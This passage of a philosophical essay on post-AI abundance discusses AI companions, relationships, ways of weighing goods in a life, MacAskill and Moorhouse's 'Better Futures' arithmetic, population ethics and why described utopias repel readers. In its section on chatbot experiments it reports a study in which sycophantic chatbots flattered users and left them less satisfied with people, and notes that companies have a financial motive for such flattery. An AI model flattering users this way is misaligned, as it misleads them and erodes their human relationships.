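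Shared experience is the easiest of these for engineers to supply. Ruan and colleagues cite a newspaper report about a woman in love with ChatGPT whose companion lost its memories of her every 30,000 words, roughly once a week. Each time, she grieved and cried with friends as if after a breakup. Users of Replika, a companion app, have complained about having to remind their companions of their names. These complaints may soon be out of date. According to HotNews.ro, Altman has predicted that within about six months ChatGPT could have "perfect context" on a user's whole life.

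The woman's grief also shows that people can treat a machine as irreplaceable. The companion that greeted her each week was as clever and affectionate as the last, but it didn't remember what they had been through together. She would have had no reason to cry if she had wanted only affection. Her attachment also left her dependent on a company that could change or withdraw the product whenever it liked. Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue in *Cruel companionship* that companion products promise intimacy while their structure rules out a genuinely reciprocal relationship. They say an update can feel like losing a loved one to heavily dependent users.

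Better memory would not enable a companion to confide in anyone. In an example from Ruan and colleagues, Alice and Bill tell each other their fears and memories, but a chatbot has none of its own to tell. If Rui is a program, his stories about growing up in Porto are invented, and Joan would have confided in him for years without learning anything about anybody. More fluent stories would deceive her more thoroughly. The program could confide in her only if it had an inner life to tell her about.

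Pope Leo XIV's 2026 letter on AI is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence", according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). He signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, the Church's response to the condition of industrial workers. Catholics who believe that God creates each human soul have a reason to deny that any machine could be a friend, however well it talks. Someone without that belief has to ask whether the machine is conscious.

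Human couples would also have fewer sacrifices to make for each other. Today, Alice might collect Bill from the airport although she dislikes driving, and Bill might move to Palo Alto for her career although he would rather stay in New York. Ruan and colleagues cite research in which willingness to make sacrifices is associated with greater well-being for both partners, though happy couples may just be more willing to make them. In Joan's world, a car would drive itself to the airport and Alice would have no career to move for. Abundance would remove many of the ways people now show they care about each other, even if nobody bought a machine companion. Some would remain, because people would still have to be patient with each other, and two people who want to live in different places would still have to decide whose wish comes first.

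### What experiments on chatbots can tell us

Many people already use AI for company. The Institute for Human Ecology's *AI Companions* collects three American surveys from 2025. In one, more than 70 per cent of teenagers had tried artificial companionship, and over half used it monthly. In another, about one in five young adults had experimented with it, and in the third, about 12 per cent of people over fifty looked to AI systems for social connection. Someone who has tried a companion may not depend on it, so these figures are weak evidence of how many friendships are at risk.

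They also don't show what the companions replace. Data & Society's *Social Snacks* argues that for many users the alternative is isolation rather than a thriving social life. One user, Trevor, compares his companion to a diet version of a girlfriend. He thinks nothing can really replace people, but that companions make life easier for those who can't find anyone. Frey's argument doesn't apply to a man who would otherwise have spent the evening alone, unless the companion makes him less likely to go out and meet someone later.

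*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes how companions might harm their users, the users' relationships with other people and society as a whole. It presents each causal link as a hypothesis for researchers to test, and so far they have tested very few. Ruan and colleagues found little research that estimates how chatbots affect people's mental health, and even less on how they affect relationships.

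In a randomised trial published in 2025, Fang and others assigned people to different ways of using a chatbot, such as by text or by voice, and used established questionnaires to measure their loneliness and contact with other people. But according to Ruan and colleagues, nobody in the trial had to give up chatbots. The trial can therefore show whether voice is better or worse for people than text, but not whether either is better than no chatbot. If every group had become lonelier during the trial, the cause might have been the chatbots or the time of year.

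Ruan and colleagues single out a 2026 study by Ibrahim and others as a notable exception to the lack of research on relationships. The study assigned people for three weeks to chatbots that were more or less sycophantic, or inclined to flatter and agree with their users. People who used the more sycophantic chatbots were less satisfied with their in-person interactions and more likely to go back to the chatbots. After three weeks of agreement, people may find it tiresome when a friend says they were wrong to shout at their sister. The study is some of the best evidence for the process Frey describes.

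The study mainly compared sycophantic chatbots with neutral ones, though it also included a group with no AI. Its main result is therefore about flattery, and a companion that didn't flatter might do less harm or none. Lower satisfaction after three weeks also doesn't show that anyone lost a friend.

None of this research can show how people would live with much more capable companions for decades. The participants used present-day chatbots in a society where most adults have jobs, and many had to see colleagues every day. The finding about flattery is the most likely to carry over, since people will probably still enjoy hearing that they are right. Ruan and colleagues think companies have a financial reason to provide flattery, because agreeable chatbots keep users talking. A far more capable system could flatter more skilfully. It could also encourage a user who hadn't seen her brother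 for months to visit him, if its makers had a reason to design it that way.

### More time, better health and longer lives

Defenders can reply that the same technology would give people much more time together. Zuckerberg writes that each past advance in productivity left people more time for relationships, creativity and culture. A woman who used to be too tired after work to see her friends could see them whenever she liked. Better medicine could let a man whose heart would have failed at sixty meet his grandchildren. Machines could also do the heavier work of caring for relatives, so that a daughter who no longer had to lift and wash her father might have the energy to talk to him.

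Frey considers a version of this defence in which free time lets people become rooted in family, place and community again, as they were before industry tied so much of life's meaning to paid jobs. He grants that this may be true of some people, but argues that the old communities depended on religion, duties to kin, and people staying in one place and needing their neighbours, conditions that were often constraining and sometimes oppressive. He doesn't want those conditions back, and doesn't think mass leisure would recreate them.

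His example is Sweden, which has a strong welfare state and very high life satisfaction. It also has an unusually large share of people living alone, and its younger adults appear to find less meaning in life than its older ones. This shows that comfort and security don't guarantee close ties, but it is weak evidence that comfort and security harm those ties. Someone who lives alone may see friends every day, and most Swedish adults still have jobs.

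People don't automatically spend extra time with each other, as Stevenson's history of housework shows. But a world without jobs would remove one of the most common obstacles to friendship, which is that people are rarely free at the same time.

How much more contact families would gain from longer lives would depend on their habits. Suppose Joan is 60 and would once have died at 85. If her son rang every week until then, they would have 25 × 52, or 1,300, more conversations. If medicine lets her live to 160 but he rings only once a month, they will have 100 × 12, or 1,200, which is 100 fewer despite the extra 75 years. If he rang every week for all 100 years, they would have 5,200.

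The writer Calum Chace notes in a review of *Deep Utopia* that raising children would take up too little of a very long life to give it its purpose. Twenty years is a quarter of an eighty-year life but only 2 per cent of a thousand-year one. That is a good reason not to rely on child-rearing for purpose, but parents and children still matter to each other after the children leave home. A mother who lived for a thousand years could know her daughter as an adult for most of that time. Ngo has suggested that old friends could also part for ages and still expect to meet again.

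The strongest defence against the critics is that the need that holds people together also traps them. It has kept wives with husbands they feared because they couldn't afford to leave, and elderly parents in the homes of children who resented them. If everyone had an income and good care, people could leave such relationships, and those who stayed would mostly do so because they wanted to. Some families would see much less of each other, and some of those families would be better off.

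Joan's family isn't one of those. Her son never resented ringing her, and the tax return only gave him a reason to do it on a particular evening. Now that he doesn't need her help, she can be more confident that he wants to talk to her when he rings. But without a deadline, he has to remember to ring at the end of a day when plenty of other pleasant company was available.

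## Whether more of one good makes up for less of another

Even if Joan's son stops ringing, she will have a great deal that her mother never had, including joints that don't hurt, perhaps another hundred years of life, and a clinic that could fill her evenings with bliss. One of Bostrom's main reasons for optimism is that goods like these might make up for any lack of meaning in a deep utopia. Hammerton replies that Bostrom suggests this without defending it. To know whether the gains outweigh the loss, we need an account of how to weigh the different sources of value in a life against one another, and Bostrom doesn't provide one.

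### Adding, multiplying and setting minimums

Suppose we score the lives of two people in a rich future for pleasure, love and meaning, where 0 means none and 10 is about the most that anyone has today. Felix lives in engineered bliss beyond anything people can now feel, so he scores 30 for pleasure. He hears from a cousin once a year and has a hobby he cares little about, so he scores 1 for love and 1 for meaning. Ines runs a choir, and she quarrels and makes up with her sister. She scores 5 on all three scales.

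| Rule | Felix (30, 1, 1) | Ines (5, 5, 5) | Better life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 32 | 15 | Felix's |
| Multiply the scores | 30 | 125 | Ines's |
| Require at least 3 of each good | Fails on love and meaning | Passes | Ines's |

Someone who envies Felix and someone who pities him could therefore agree about every fact of his life and disagree only about how to combine the scores.

Adding up the goods in a life is the simplest rule, and it fits many ordinary decisions. A woman who moves abroad for work she loves will see less of her friends, but we don't assume she has ruined her life. Adding also means that the value of each good doesn't depend on what else the life contains. Relief from a headache seems worth as much to a lonely man as to one with a large family.

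But adding requires an exchange rate between the goods. If a point of pleasure is worth *w* points of love or meaning, Felix's life scores 30*w* + 2 and Ines's scores 5*w* + 10, so his score is higher only if *w* is more than 0.32. Nobody knows what *w* is, but it may not matter much, because a technology that could raise pleasure without limit would eventually give Felix the higher score at any exchange rate above zero. If *w* were 0.1, he would need a little over 85 points of pleasure. Anyone who would refuse the oyster's life however long it lasted will probably dislike this result too.

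Multiplying goods together, rather than adding them, makes a serious lack of one much harder to offset. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes people whose lives go well in every respect except that they have chronic pain, severe depression or anxiety. Without that problem, they would have the best lives anyone can have today, but their well-being might be much closer to that of an ordinary life. Adding doesn't easily explain such a large drop, since one bad score among many good ones would lower the total only a little.

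Multiplying the scores also requires no exchange rate between goods. If we doubled everyone's pleasure scores, both totals would double and Ines would still be ahead. More of one good can still make up for less of another, because multiplying the scores puts lives in the same order as adding their logarithms, so each doubling of Felix's pleasure score helps him equally. He would overtake Ines at a pleasure score of 125, just over two doublings above his current score.

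Under this rule, however, a zero for any one good makes the total zero, so a hermit who loved nobody would have a worthless life no matter how much joy and meaning he found in prayer. Negative scores give absurd results. A man who scores −5 for pleasure because he is miserable, −5 for love because his family hates him, and 4 for meaning would get a total of 100, not far below Ines's. The rule also has the harsh implication that a lonely person benefits less from the same pain relief. Suppose Ines has a neighbour who scores 5 each for pleasure and meaning but only 1 for love, and a doctor has one painkiller, which would add a point of pleasure for whoever takes it. It would add 25 to Ines's total but only 5 to her neighbour's.

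Setting a minimum for each good reflects the idea that some things cannot be replaced. A man dying of thirst, for example, gains little from a larger dinner. Ruan (2026) applies this idea to whole societies in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, calling their value "non-compensatory at critical thresholds", meaning that past a certain point, more output would not make up for lost agency or social trust. Ruan leaves measuring these thresholds for later.

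Wherever the minimum is set, small differences near it will matter too much. If the minimum is 3, someone who scores 300 for pleasure, 300 for love and 2.9 for meaning would rank below someone who scores 3 for each. The rule also doesn't rank two people who both meet the minimum, so comparing them still requires adding or multiplying their scores.

None of these rules is right about every case, but Bostrom's defence depends on them less than Felix's case does. The people Bostrom imagines have friends, traditions and games as well as bliss. Suppose one of them, Nadia, scores 30 for pleasure, 4 for love and 2 for meaning. Her total is 36 if we add the scores and 240 if we multiply them. She does better than Ines either way, and only a rule requiring a minimum score above 2 would count against her. It is plausible that other goods can make up for a moderate loss of meaning, as Bostrom hopes,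 but much less plausible that they can make up for having almost no love or meaning.

### A wonderful future that falls far short of the best

Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, both at the research organisation Forethought, apply multiplication to whole futures. They call a future "best feasible" if it is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and "mostly great" if it is at least half as good as that. They define "half as good" by comparing the certainty of a given future with a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. If the coin toss would be better, the given future is less than half as good as the best.

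Moorhouse and MacAskill's example of a future that seems hard to improve on is a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy lives, free to do almost anything that harms nobody. Bargaining has replaced war, and Earth is a natural paradise. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even this future could have a flaw that removes much of its potential value, and that the people living there might never notice. These people might own conscious digital beings and give them far worse lives than they could have had. Or they might all be so alike that the world would lose most of the value of variety.

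One such flaw would be a mistake about well-being. The main theories of well-being often have the same practical implications today, but a civilisation that could design new kinds of beings would have to choose between them. It might create "happiness machines" that live in bliss without autonomy or growth. If an objective-list theory is true, a future full of them would lose almost everything of value. But if hedonism is true, a future of friendship and hard-won achievement could waste resources that would have produced far more bliss in the machines.

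To show how much such mistakes could reduce a future's value, Moorhouse and MacAskill score a future between 0 and 1 on each of several factors and multiply the scores. Their published figures fit five factors, with every score equally likely. The average score is then 0.5, but the expected value of the future is about 0.03, since 0.5 multiplied by itself five times is 0.031. A future at the 75th percentile has a value of only 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile has a value of 0.48. A single low score can make a future's value low even when its average score is high. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth has an average of 0.74 but a value of only 0.07.

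Much of this result comes from the rule for combining the scores. Averaging the five scores would give an expected value of 0.5, half of the maximum. In the model, success on one factor is also independent of success on the others, but a society wise enough to treat digital beings well might also be more likely to understand well-being.

That second assumption matters a great deal. Suppose each of the five factors has an even chance of scoring 1 or 0. All five score 1 only once in 32 times if they are independent, but half the time if they succeed or fail together. In a discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), his summary of the argument for the Effective Altruism Forum, MacAskill points out that a single decision-maker would make the factors succeed or fail together, which is a reason to favour autocracy outside our solar system. He says he feels torn about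 this and strongly shares the usual presumption in favour of liberal, decentralised societies.

An excellent future could be likely even if very few possible futures are excellent. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) makes a comparison with flying machines. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them. People could likewise bring about an excellent future if enough of them worked out what it required and wanted it.

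People may also misread the low scores. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a 2026 exchange with readers, Moorhouse warns against picturing a future with only one hundred-thousandth of the best possible value as barren or hollow. He says the joy, freedom and discovery in it would be entirely real and could far exceed everything people have enjoyed so far. Joan could therefore have an excellent life in a future that scored close to zero, so the argument he makes with MacAskill gives little support to the strong reading of the objection, on which the promised futures would be bad to live in.

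### The loss from dying out and the loss from settling for less

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) uses the possibility of a low score to argue that improving the future may be as important as making sure there is one. It compares two numbers. *S* is the chance that humanity avoids a catastrophe this century that would leave the future with almost no value, such as extinction or a takeover by AI systems whose existence is worth nothing. *F* is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids such a catastrophe, as a share of the best feasible future. The overall expected value of the future is *S* × *F*.

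This multiplication is less controversial than multiplying pleasure by love. It is the ordinary way to value a gamble, like multiplying a lottery prize by the chance of winning it. Someone who rejects the five-factor model can still accept this multiplication and use a higher value for *F*.

MacAskill says his own estimates are close to an *S* of 80 per cent and an *F* of 10 per cent, which make the future worth 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 per cent of the best. Removing all risk of catastrophe, with *F* unchanged, would raise its value to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the surviving future as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would raise its value to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, which MacAskill states is 36 times the first gain. Raising *F* from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe, because 0.8 × 0.125 is also 10 per cent.

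The ratio is *S*(1 − *F*) / *F*(1 − *S*), so it is very sensitive to both estimates:

| Chance of survival (*S*) | Value if we survive (*F*) | Gain from certain survival | Gain from the best future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |
| 50% | 10% | 5 points | 45 points | 9 |
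| 80% | 80% | 16 points | 16 points | 1 |

MacAskill gives the ratios in the top three rows. In the fourth row, the chance of disaster from AI is 50 per cent, and the loss from a poor future is still nine times the loss from disaster. One reader had objected that people who study the problem closely put the chance of disaster far above 10 per cent. In the last row, we would get 80 per cent of the possible value just by surviving, and the two losses are equal. Most of the argument therefore depends on whether a future in which we survive would be so far below the best.

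The figure of 36 also comes from comparing two complete solutions, which nobody expects to achieve. On MacAskill's numbers, one extra percentage point of *F* is worth eight times as much as one extra point of *S*, so effort would be better spent on survival if a point of *F* were more than eight times as hard to gain.

MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view, so he claims only that the two kinds of work are in the same range of importance. He suggests preventing a small group from seizing power, giving AI systems good values, and deciding carefully what rights digital beings should have. He also argues that reducing the risks of AI and engineered diseases looked hopeless a decade ago, until people worked on it. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether anyone is safer as a result, which is a fair question because research on a danger can increase without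 the danger shrinking.

Another newsletter reader objected that urgency matters as well as scale. If the risk of catastrophe is unusually high in the next few years, people could deal with it now and improve the future later. Forethought replied that the basic point was right but the case for waiting was overstated. Waiting would be a mistake if an early decision, such as who may claim the resources of space, turned out to be hard to reverse.

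One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that survival could be bad, for instance if people created vast numbers of digital minds that suffered. In MacAskill's terms, *F* would be negative and a higher *S* would make things worse. He agreed with the core of this and said it was part of his reason for working on the subject. Another reader argued that surviving this century is not enough if humanity dies out in the next. MacAskill answered that a later extinction would reduce the value of both kinds of work equally, and the arithmetic supports this. If it halved the value of every surviving future, the gains would fall to 1 point and 36 points, and their ratio would stay the same.

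MacAskill had also suggested that a world that somebody has to save from catastrophe is probably badly coordinated, and so unlikely to flourish afterwards. A reader replied that competition between companies, scientists and countries causes much of the danger from AI but has also driven much of human progress, so a world that only just survived might do very well. MacAskill thinks it is unclear whether the benefits of competition would continue after advanced AI.

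In the exchange with Moorhouse, a reader questioned aiming at a narrow target. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to an island. The reader would rather think of society as a ship already at sea, and improve the ship so that it moves reliably towards better waters. If people will probably miss the island, they may do better to make steady improvements on the way. MacAskill's own proposal is closer to this than the island comparison suggests. He wants society to reach a state he calls viatopia, from which it could find its way to a very good future without deciding now what that future is.

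### Many lives or excellent ones

Critics often suspect that these authors mostly value the number of people. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, made the best-known calculation of how many people the future could hold. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars, and that advanced computers around each star could perform 10⁴² operations a second. Simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second, so these computers could run about 10³⁸ minds at once.

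Bostrom concludes that for every century humanity delays settling the supercluster, it loses the potential for about 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. Even if the settlers were biological humans, averaging ten billion per star, the loss would be more than ten trillion lives a second.

Nick Bostrom recommends putting safety ahead of developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so lowering the risk of never settling them by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He therefore thinks that standard utilitarians should prioritize reducing existential risk, the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of potential, above everything else.

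Bostrom assumes only that the lives in his calculation would be worth living, which he calls a weak assumption because people commonly think that about most lives today. He adds that his conclusion also holds for someone who thinks welfare includes meaningful relationships, noble character and the appreciation of beauty, as long as each additional life counts in full and later lives count as much as earlier ones. So he doesn't exclude love from a good life, but his figures would be the same if everyone in the supercluster were lonely and only just glad to be alive.

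The total view in population ethics ranks populations by their total well-being. Ten billion people with a well-being of 80 each have a total of 800 billion. A trillion people with a well-being of 1 each have a total of 1,000 billion, so the larger population is better on this view. Derek Parfit used the name "repugnant conclusion" for the general result that, however good the lives in one population are, a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better.

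Moorhouse and MacAskill describe alternatives that avoid ranking the trillion mediocre lives above the ten billion excellent ones. On a critical-level view, the value a life adds is its well-being minus some positive level. If that level is 10, the ten billion lives at 80 are worth 10 billion × 70, or 700 billion, while the trillion lives at 1 are worth 1 trillion × −9, or minus 9 trillion. This protects quality, but it implies that the existence of a trillion people who are glad to be alive is a disaster. Variable-value views combine total and average well-being, so the fall in the average from 80 to 1 can count against the larger population.

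Even on the total view, many mediocre lives are better than one excellent life only if each mediocre life takes few enough resources. Suppose the resources that support one life at 80 could instead support a hundred lives at 1. The hundred lives would have the larger total, but if the same resources could support only fifty of them, the one excellent life would be better. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses of resources to be far better than most others. They quote Bertrand Russell, who said he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. They doubt he meant it literally, but they think friendship and love, as well as pleasure, might reach heights that present human brains can't support. If so, a total utilitarian might choose fewer and better lives.

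Some of their low estimates of the future are still partly due to the number of good lives. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a society that filled only the Milky Way with wonderful lives would achieve about one 20-billionth of the value it could have. A reader who cares only about how good each life is could accept this without being disappointed.

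Someone might avoid that result by holding that there is a limit to how much value humanity can add, and that a common-sense utopia around one star already gets halfway there. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that bad things would then matter enormously if we counted them separately, with a similar limit. One star system's worth of misery, scattered thinly across the universe, would get halfway to the limit of how bad things can be, and the future could no longer be mostly great. Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit avoids this, but it has a strange result. A million galaxies of misery would cancel out a million equally good ones, so adding one pleasant solar system would make the whole future mostly great.

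*Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* criticizes an earlier book by MacAskill for wanting a future whose main goal is to create as many humans or "posthumans" as possible. This criticism fits the calculation in *Astronomical Waste* better than the 2025 essays. In those essays, MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss several theories of population without assuming the total view, and they worry about people who are right about numbers but wrong about well-being. Their five-factor model can also apply to a world of any size.

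Most of the other accounts of a good future don't depend on the total view. The narrator of Bostrom's letter describes one person's life, and Yudkowsky and Ngo are mainly concerned with how people would live. Amodei's case for curing disease would be just as strong if the population never grew. *Astronomical Waste* itself considers people who care about those who exist now or will exist anyway, rather than about creating additional lives. Bostrom thinks they too should want to avoid extinction, but would have more reason to hurry, so that people alive today could benefit before they died.

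A larger population also can't compensate anyone in the way that Bostrom's riches might compensate Nadia. If Nadia has less meaning in her life but more pleasure, she is the one who gets the pleasure. If Joan loses touch with her son and another trillion people come into existence around distant stars, the world may be better on the total view, but those people get the benefit and Joan still doesn't hear from her son.

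## Why described utopias repel people, and whether free choice is the answer

Many people would find Joan's life faintly depressing, even though she has no pain, no bills and plenty of time. Kelsey Piper reacted similarly to the futures she read about, and readers of utopias felt like this centuries before anyone wrote about AI. Few readers have wanted to live in the country Thomas More describes in *Utopia* (1516), where all fifty-four cities look alike and citizens need permission to travel between them. If almost everyone who hears about a supposedly good future dislikes it, it may not be good, or good futures may just be very hard to describe.

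### Dull, homogeneous and alien

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* that utopias repel people mostly because describing them in detail tends to make them sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because they contain no conflict, and people get much of their satisfaction, humour and closeness from facing difficulties together. They sound homogeneous because a writer can describe only a few ways of life, each of which would suit a small share of the population. They sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they can't easily name, so any invented world seems to lack something.

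Karnofsky's main example is *Walden Two* (1948), a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a planned community. Its members work four hours a day on average and spend the rest of their time on music, chess or tennis. Karnofsky grants that each of these details would improve most people's lives, but he pictures fake smiles, and somebody half-heartedly playing tennis while wondering what it's all for. He likes the community even less for raising children in common and treating personal thanks as taboo.

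Some of this reaction comes from Karnofsky's imagination, since people with a four-hour workday can still take tennis seriously. But readers who dislike the taboo on thanks in Walden Two have understood it correctly. It would make friendship harder, because thanking people is one way we show that we noticed what they did.

Karnofsky traces the complaint about dullness to George Orwell's essay *Can Socialists Be Happy?* (1943). Orwell thought that every attempt to describe permanent happiness had failed. He compared the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks that happiness consists in not having toothache. He found the Cratchits' Christmas dinner in Dickens convincing because it comes once a year to a family that is usually short of food. People usually cite the essay for the dullness of utopia, but Orwell also made the critics' point about relationships. He concluded that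 socialists should aim for human brotherhood rather than happiness, because he thought people really want a world in which they love one another instead of swindling and murdering one another.

The society in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) has the technology, wealth and peace that ought to make it a utopia, and many of its characters insist that it is one. The state engineers and raises every child. Nobody has a lasting love, and one boy remembers with horror having to wait nearly four weeks for a girl. Karnofsky suspects that this kind of dystopia is easy to write, because any future described in enough detail already makes readers worry about sameness and strangeness.

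That is a little unfair to Huxley. His characters have no parents, and readers would count that as a loss even in a familiar setting. A version of the novel that kept families and romance and got rid of disease would frighten people much less.

In the best-known exchange in *Brave New World*, a man called the Savage says he wants poetry, danger, freedom and sin. The Controller, Mustapha Mond, replies that the Savage is claiming the right to be unhappy, to grow old and to catch typhoid, and the Savage claims them all. He agrees too quickly, because Mond has given some argument that great tragedies need an unstable society, but none that poetry needs typhoid. People who find utopia dull often make the same mistake of assuming that we can't have the good things in life without the bad.

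Karnofsky's diagnosis also does not easily explain why people once loved detailed utopias. Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888) describes life in a socialist Boston in the year 2000. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Why utopias still matter*, the novel's admirers founded Bellamy Societies around the United States to campaign for reforms, and some 200 utopian books came out between 1887 and 1895. The writer thinks that industrialised war and totalitarianism then made utopia seem naive or sinister. Karnofsky saw signs of this attitude at the annual conference of the Society for Utopian Studies, where people often used "utopian" as an insult and one person associated the idea with totalitarianism.

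After the twentieth century, people have good reason to fear anyone who wants to force a plan on a whole society. But we can learn much less from that history about whether people would enjoy living in a good society that nobody had forced on them.

### What several hundred people said

Karnofsky also tried to find out which utopias people like. He took the most appealing descriptions he could find, mainly from an anthology of mostly fiction, and added some of his own. Several hundred people, most of them on the political left, rated the descriptions through the online platform Positly. None averaged as high as 4 on a five-point scale.

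Single features scored far higher. In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky reports that ending hunger, ending violent conflict and ending discrimination by race or gender each averaged 4.5 or more.

The gap may arise partly because a full description gives people more to object to. If a described world has ten features, and each independently appeals to 90 per cent of people, only about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰) will like all ten. The average rating can also be mediocre when many people are enthusiastic. If half the respondents would love to live in a world and rate it 5, while the other half rate it 2, the average is 3.5.

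The scores therefore show, unsurprisingly, that no single way of life pleased nearly everyone. In *Icely's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, a commenter discussing Karnofsky's essays points out that no concrete utopia would please everyone alive today, and doesn't see why that should stop anyone from describing one.

The description that scored best emphasised freedom. People in it can live as they like as long as they leave others alone. They can buy and sell anything, and choose what they do each day and how their children learn. Karnofsky was surprised that people on the left liked it best. A utopia he wrote that centred on government scored very badly.

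But besides freedom, this description promises that everyone can afford whatever they want and feels happy and fulfilled, "with strong friendships and daily activities that they enjoy". It stipulates these friendships without explaining how people would keep them in a world of abundance, as a critic might ask. Freedom does seem to have some appeal of its own, because a version that left out happiness, wealth and fulfilment still came third.

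### From a world without cancer to constant bliss

Karnofsky starts from the present and changes it by degrees, since people agree about single improvements more easily than about whole worlds. His range runs from a world identical to today's except that cancer doesn't exist to one where everyone feels the greatest possible pleasure all the time. He doesn't expect any one of these worlds to satisfy most readers, but he hopes each reader will find one between the two extremes that satisfies them.

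| World | What changes | What stays | Likely complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cancer | One disease disappears | Everything else | It improves too little |
| No agreed evils | Hunger, other diseases, violence and prejudice go too | Jobs, ambition and heartbreak | It is better but not inspiring |
| Art, games and science | Nobody has to work for food or medical care | Careers, rivalry, romance and religion | The work isn't important enough |
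| The same, with calmer people | Failure and jealousy hurt much less | Careers and most social life | It is a little dull and strange |
| Pure pleasure | Everyone is in bliss | Almost nothing | Life as we know it has gone |

The middle world is more inventive than it looks in the table. One of its artworks lets the audience live the first fifty years of an invented person's life, including a long marriage and a painful divorce. Just after the divorce, the character wanders into a bar where a band is playing music that fits the moment exactly, and the experience ends. People call the whole experience a song and review it as one.

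Karnofsky expects some readers to want more meaningful work than art, games and science, such as saving lives. He replies that most people don't save lives now, and that those who do aren't noticeably happier or more fulfilled, as far as he can tell. This is a fair reply about heroic work, but Joan only wanted the builders' merchant to need his accounts done. People in the middle world do need one another in this way, because artists depend on others to promote their work, manage their money and do repairs. Karnofsky doesn't explain why machines wouldn't do these jobs better.

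He also covers love quickly, saying it seems that people would still meet partners, raise families and practise religion mostly as they do today. Like Altman's remark that people will still love their families, this assumes that the rest of life can change enormously without changing how people treat each other.

### When dislike is evidence

Carlsmith, who divided utopias into concrete and sublime ones, worries that worlds like these are too close to our own. *Actually possible* (2021) quotes Bostrom's example of great apes considering whether to evolve into humans. The apes list having a lot of bananas among the advantages. Bostrom says that humans can now have as many bananas as they like, but that there is more to being human than that.

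The apes are right about the bananas but have no idea what else they would gain. An accurate account of human life, including string quartets and mortgages, would probably have appealed to them less than the bananas. Likewise, people might dislike a true description of a wonderful future because they lack the abilities they would need to appreciate it.

But the apes couldn't have foreseen factory farms or nuclear weapons either, so their ignorance gave them no more reason to expect something better than bananas than something worse. Bostrom's example is a good reason not to trust one's dislike of a described utopia too much, but it is an equally good reason not to trust anyone's promise that the parts we can't imagine will be lovely.

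In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky says he thinks a good future would shock us, as our world would have shocked our ancestors. But he also calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" a terrible argument, because most possible changes are for the worse and very few discomforts come from things getting better.

If people dislike descriptions of good futures almost as often as bad ones, their dislike is weak evidence that a future is bad. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that nine people in ten would dislike an honest description of a bad future, and eight in ten would dislike an honest description of a good one. If a future seems equally likely to be good or bad, learning that someone dislikes its description should raise our estimate that it is bad from 50 per cent to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent. If only two in ten disliked descriptions of good futures, the estimate would rise to about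 82 per cent. Karnofsky's survey suggests that the first case is closer to the truth, at least for descriptions as detailed as the ones he used.

A specific complaint can be much better evidence. A villager in the year 1020 who was told about a modern city might think it sounded horrible, because most people there live among strangers, grown children move hundreds of miles from their parents, and the old often die in institutions. She would be wrong to conclude that our lives are worse than hers overall, because she hasn't seen what it's like to expect every baby to live. But she would be right that people had lost something when they stopped knowing everyone they met.

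People sometimes dislike a utopia even after they have lived in one. On the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, the philosopher Agnes Callard reads out William James's account of a model community with lectures, soda fountains and no poverty, crime or police. James went for a day and stayed for a week, spellbound. When he left, he caught himself saying "Ouf! What a relief!" and longing for something savage. A bad description can't explain his reaction, since he had been there. But he had also chosen to extend his stay, and he was a visitor with a life to go back to. His relief is evidence that comfort and good lectures weren't enough for him, but it is weak evidence about how well the residents' lives were going.

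### The reversal test

In 2006 Bostrom and Ord proposed the reversal test, a way to check whether people oppose a change only because it is a change. Suppose someone thinks that increasing some quantity, such as the length of human life, would make things worse. The test is to ask her whether reducing it would make things better. If she thinks that longer and shorter lives would both be worse, she is claiming that the present length happens to be about the best possible. Bostrom and Ord say she then needs to explain why. If she can't, they suspect the same status quo bias that affects people's answers about the experience machine.

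The test is useful against some critics of abundance. Many of them fear that families will drift apart if relatives no longer need each other's help. One can ask them whether relatives today need each other too little. If so, governments could abolish pensions to make elderly parents rely on their children. Very few critics want this, so they have to explain why people in rich countries now depend on their relatives to about the right degree, when their great-grandparents depended on theirs far more and people in the future may depend on theirs far less.

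Bostrom and Ord add a second version of their test for people who think they can explain why the current level of intelligence is best. In their example, a chemical gets into the water supply and will slightly lower everyone's intelligence, so the authorities use a permanent treatment that raises it by the same amount. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, which will leave everyone a little more intelligent than they are used to. Hardly anybody would want to put the chemical back. But if people would be glad to keep the improvement then, it's hard to see why they should have opposed the same improvement when there was no chemical.

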